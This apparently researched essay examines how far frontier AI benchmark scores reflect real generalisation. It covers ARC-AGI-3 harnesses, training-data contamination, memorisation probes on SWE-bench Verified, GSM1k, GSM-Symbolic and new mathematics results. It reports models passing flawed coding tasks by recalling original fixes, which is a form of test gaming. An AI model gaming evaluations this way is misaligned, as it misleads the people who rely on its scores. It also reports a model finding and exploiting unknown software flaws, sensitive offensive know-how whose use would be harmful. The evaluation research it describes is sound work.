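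Comparisons between models are fair only when the models use the same harness. OpenAI's announcement of Astra put its 99.9% in the same row as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote saying that Astra had used a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the two figures spread widely without that caveat, including in TNW's own coverage. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large increase for about two months.

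### Help from people who know the games

The foundation had originally refused to count any harness in its official scores because it held that a truly general system shouldn't need one. Its strongest evidence came from a harness that researchers at Duke University had built for a few of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness contained its designers' understanding of some games, which didn't carry over to the rest.

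Memory settings are a different kind of help because they contain no information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted this distinction in July, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format but allowing general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that comparisons become less equal when each developer uses its own settings, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

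The annual competition does allow software made for the games. Entries must run offline, so they can't use the largest commercial models. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56% on the games reserved for the competition. The team's entry that won the halfway stage in June used Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, which played each game by writing and running short Python programs. The team found that giving the model hand-made tools made it play worse. These scores are far above those of small models on the main leaderboard, but they partly measure the ingenuity of the people who built the systems.

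### What Astra did differently

Astra's notes stood out for being short and exact, although the foundation had seen other models write similar ones. They looked something like code and recorded where things were, how they affected one another and which actions to take in which order. One note gave the turn number and then "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player and "empty" means it was carrying nothing. Another listed a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms, so that Astra could carry out the plan over several turns without working it out again.

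A note like this records a rule in a form the model can use later, which Opus 4.7 failed to do in the painting game. The foundation saw this in replays but didn't test what would happen if Astra had to write its notes in ordinary sentences. Algebraic notation can't be enough by itself, because Claude Opus 5 also used it in July and scored 30.2%.

The foundation also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. Such a check could have exposed Opus 4.7's false theory about teleporting before Opus reached the second level. The human testers had no such tools, so these runs aren't comparable with theirs.

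With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected models to need much more exploration than people even after they could finish a game. A leading model that understands how a game works usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This may be one reason scores rose so abruptly, since each game a model comes to understand adds a lot to its score at once.

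### What the games leave out

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove that. The games are closed and deterministic, meaning that each level has a fixed goal and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A player can therefore test a theory with one or two moves and trust the result. The agent running the café in Stockholm couldn't be that sure whether its opening hours were reducing its sales. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

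The score also measures efficiency only by the number of actions, so it leaves out cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. More importantly for Chollet's definition, the score counts only the experience a player gains during the game and leaves out how much a model practiced similar games in training.

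Results from Witness, another private collection of interactive puzzle games, made by Guanghan Ning, suggest that this matters. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness in July, level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and Ning thinks the pattern fits training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether that model's much higher score on ARC-AGI-3 would carry over to Witness.

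## How can transfer be told apart from familiarity with the training data?

Ning's suspicion about Claude Opus 5 was that it had practised on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, not that it had seen the hidden games themselves. A model can be familiar with a test in several ways. Take a problem from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school maths problems. A man writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. How many pages does he write in a year? (The answer is 624.)

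| What the model saw in training | Example | Does keeping the test secret prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact item | This problem and its answer | Yes |
| A paraphrase | The same sum about a woman and her two cousins | Mostly |
| The method | A textbook page on turning weekly amounts into yearly ones | No |
| Tasks of the same kind | A million computer-generated word problems with checked answers | No |

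Keeping test questions secret prevents people from rewording them, though someone may still write an equivalent question by chance. If the test is meant to measure school maths, it isn't a problem that a model already knows the method, since schools teach those methods. Practice on similar tasks matters more when people treat the score as a sign of broader ability.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can train a model for a secret test without seeing it. The model invents puzzles in the test's format and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few hidden puzzles will be very different from one the model has practised. For this reason, Chollet argued in 2019 that a test of general ability should be new to the developer as well as to the system. Otherwise, the score partly measures how well the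 developer prepared.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. In those puzzles, each number in a grid stands for a colour. When Gemini 3 Deep Think was given a puzzle in numbers, its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Both colours were correct, although the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or give the colour code. The model had clearly learned about ARC puzzles in training. This doesn't show how much it was trained to solve them, because it could have learned the code from web pages that discuss the public puzzles.

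### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to look for test items in the training data. Developers usually search for matching strings of text, such as 13 words in a row for GPT-3 or 50 characters for GPT-4. This finds copies but misses most paraphrases.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched by meaning instead. They used Olmo 3, whose training data is public, and searched all the data from its later training and 1% from its original training. Software found the passages closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether they posed the same task or revealed its solution. Every problem in MBPP, the set of short Python exercises, had at least one match, as did 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best of the usual filters would have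 removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces matches and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. The researchers also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzle test in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, a mistake the Olmo team has since fixed.

Some matches between test questions and training data are unavoidable. One MBPP exercise, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written. To see whether matches affect scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both that half and the half it was not trained on, but stayed at about 28% on a related test of detective puzzles. They call this shallow generalisation because the training helped with the rest of MuSR but not with the related test.

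The evidence that nothing else improved is weak. Guessing would score about 24% on the detective puzzles, so they may have been too hard for the model to show any improvement. Training on reworded MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, a different coding test, from 55% to 67%.

In a more realistic experiment, the 10,000 training examples included four reworded versions each of some MuSR problems and none of the others. On those other problems, three small models scored about 10 to 11 points higher than copies trained without the reworded versions, though part of Olmo 3's advantage arose because its other copy got worse. Contamination can therefore inflate scores even on test questions that have no match in the training data. Outsiders can't search the training data of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 for matches, because the developers don't publish it.

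### Marker strings and tests of memory

Test creators can put a unique random string, called a canary string, in every file they publish. Developers can then remove any document that contains it from their training data. If a model can reproduce the string, some of those documents were probably in its training data. The method works only if developers apply the filter and people who copy the questions also copy the string.

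SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of coding agents until early 2026, has 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The reports and their fixes were public before the benchmark existed, so a marker in the benchmark's own files wouldn't remove them from training data.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a way to test whether models remember the tasks. GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a snippet of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the line numbers of a change after seeing only the task's ID. These models had certainly seen some of the answers, but their recitation doesn't show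 how much this raised their scores. A model that can't recite an answer may also have benefited from seeing it.

Faults in the benchmark gave a better idea of how much familiarity with the training data affects scores. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a function with a particular name that wasn't in the task description, so an agent could pass only by luck or by knowing the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth about six percentage points on the full test. Its reasoning on one of them included the statement that a parameter missing from the task description was probably added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software.

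OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where models could recite much less from memory. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI later audited those tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of them were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests rejected correct work, which lowers scores, while others passed incomplete fixes, which raises them.

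Statistical tests for memorization measure the probability a model assigns to the exact wording of test items. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, found that models which assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's wording tended to show a larger drop in score from GSM8K to new problems of the same kind (rank correlation about 0.6). This is good evidence that memorization mattered across the group, but it can't settle the question for a single model, which may assign a sentence a high probability just because it is ordinary English.

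### Writing a new version of an old test

The new problems in that study make up GSM1k, a test set built to match GSM8K. People wrote them without help from AI, aiming for the same number of steps as in the original problems. The researchers then discarded some to match the size of the answers, which left 1,205. To check the match, they asked people to pick the one new problem out of five. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which came out before GSM8K was published or widely copied, also did about equally well on both sets.

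In 2024 the largest drop in score on the new problems was about 8%. Models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Memory explained only part of the performance of the models that did drop, since Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

A twin benchmark has to be replaced once it becomes public or too easy, and GSM1k is of little use for testing the models of 2026. The best models already scored over 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, which leaves almost no room for a gap, and the researchers had promised to publish the new problems by June 2025.

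### What an eight-point gap can mean

Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 82% on a new one. The model may have memorised some of the old answers, but the new questions may also be harder, contain larger numbers or be less clearly worded. The new answer key may have more mistakes in it, because people have had less time to correct them. If the prompt includes worked examples from the old test, they may be less helpful for the new one.

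The gap may even be due to chance. With 100 questions in each test, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.82 × 0.18/100) ≈ 0.049,

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 18 points. The model could be equally good at both. With 1,000 questions in each test, the interval runs from 5 to 11 points, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

A larger sample doesn't help if the new test is harder. To measure the difference in difficulty, the tester needs results from people or a model that can't have seen either test. Suppose a model from before the old test was published scores 50% on the old questions and 44% on the new ones, so its odds of success fall from 1 to 0.79. Suppose also that the newer model scores 90% on the old test and 82% on the new one. If the difference in difficulty lowers its odds in the same proportion, from 9 to 7.1, it should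 score about 88% on the new test. Difficulty would then account for about two of the eight points it lost, leaving about six to explain.

Even a gap due entirely to memory is a poor measure of how much the model memorised. If it always gets memorised questions right and gets 82% of the others right, then the share m that it memorised satisfies

m + 0.82(1 − m) = 0.90,

so m is about 44%. The model would have solved most of those questions anyway. A model that can solve 98% of new questions would gain only one point by memorising half the old test. The small gaps among the leading models in 2024 are therefore consistent with a lot of memorisation, but they also mean that memorisation had little effect on the scores.

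### Changing the numbers

An easier approach is to alter old questions instead of writing new ones. For GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested consistently did worse on the altered versions, and they concluded that the models weren't really reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of those models and found a statistically significant drop in only eight. They treated the 50 versions of a problem as related, since counting them as separate problems would make the results look more certain than they are. The altered problems also tended to contain larger numbers, although the original study had said that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. After the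 researchers allowed for number size, four of the eight drops were no longer significant. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a program to do the sums, which suggests that its trouble was with arithmetic. Only two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, had drops that the researchers could not explain except by learned patterns.

A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since there were only 100 original problems. But the study seriously weakens the claim that models in general fail when the numbers change. It covers only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The closest result for a leading 2026 model comes from the disguised planning problems, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer problems when random strings replaced the names.

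Altering a question can reveal that a model memorised the answer, but not that it was trained on many problems of the same kind, because the method it learned from them also solves the altered version.

### Tasks newer than the training data

Testers can also use tasks that didn't exist when the model was trained. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that its models had read about the older flaws, so it built another version using flaws from June to August 2026.

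| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitBench, June–August 2026 flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

The drops are far larger than any in GSM1k, and exposure to the old flaws during training is an obvious possible cause. But OpenAI's announcement gives no evidence that the two versions are equally hard. The newer flaws may be in better-protected software, for example. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about, so it can't have learned them from its training data.

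Comparing the two models on the newer flaws is more informative because both faced the same tasks, but it still depends on when each model's training data ended. Astra came out in September 2026, and a developer may add training data until shortly before release.

### Problems that nobody had solved

If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in the training data. Unsolved problems are therefore the strongest check against remembered answers, provided they really are unsolved. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, had marked them as open because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had helped Bloom by finding published solutions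 in a literature search, but it hadn't solved the problems itself.

Later results are very different. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt and took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro-level computing. The results covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, according to one ranking that thezvi cites in *New Math from OpenAI*.

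Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

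The October results included a major advance on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis implies that a certain function is never zero in a particular region. According to thezvi, earlier work had ruled out zeros only in an area that gets steadily thinner, whereas the model ruled them out in a whole strip. This was one of the few results that took more than one prompt, so the model may have had more help from people than usual. But nobody had published so strong a result before, so the model can't have copied the proof from the literature.

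These results refute the idea that models can only repeat answers from their training data. But 9% (372 out of 4,000) isn't a meaningful success rate, because the 372 include partial progress and the problems vary enormously in difficulty. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland has urged OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI didn't publish them, so outsiders can't see what the model is unable to do. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself. If so, its answers to them would still be new, but that would be little evidence that the problems were hard, since nobody had asked them before.

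A model's answers may also come from unpublished work. After OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, an academic suggested that its model might have drawn on his unpublished research. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI denies this.

Even a new theorem can rely on familiar methods. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results by an early version of Astra. Two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. An improved estimate of how tightly balls can pack in high-dimensional space depended on an argument from 2016. A result in group theory, the study of certain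 algebraic structures, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called that result "creative". Mathematicians also build new proofs from old ideas, so the complaint is more about credit than about whether the theorems are new.

New mathematics is much weaker evidence of transfer between fields. Models practise mathematics extensively during reinforcement learning, so a model that proves a new theorem is still working in a familiar field. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that it was a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system trained specifically for mathematics. But general-purpose models also train on a great deal of mathematics. To find out whether that training helps in another field, such as biology,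 OpenAI would have to train a copy of the model without it and compare the two on unsolved problems in that field.
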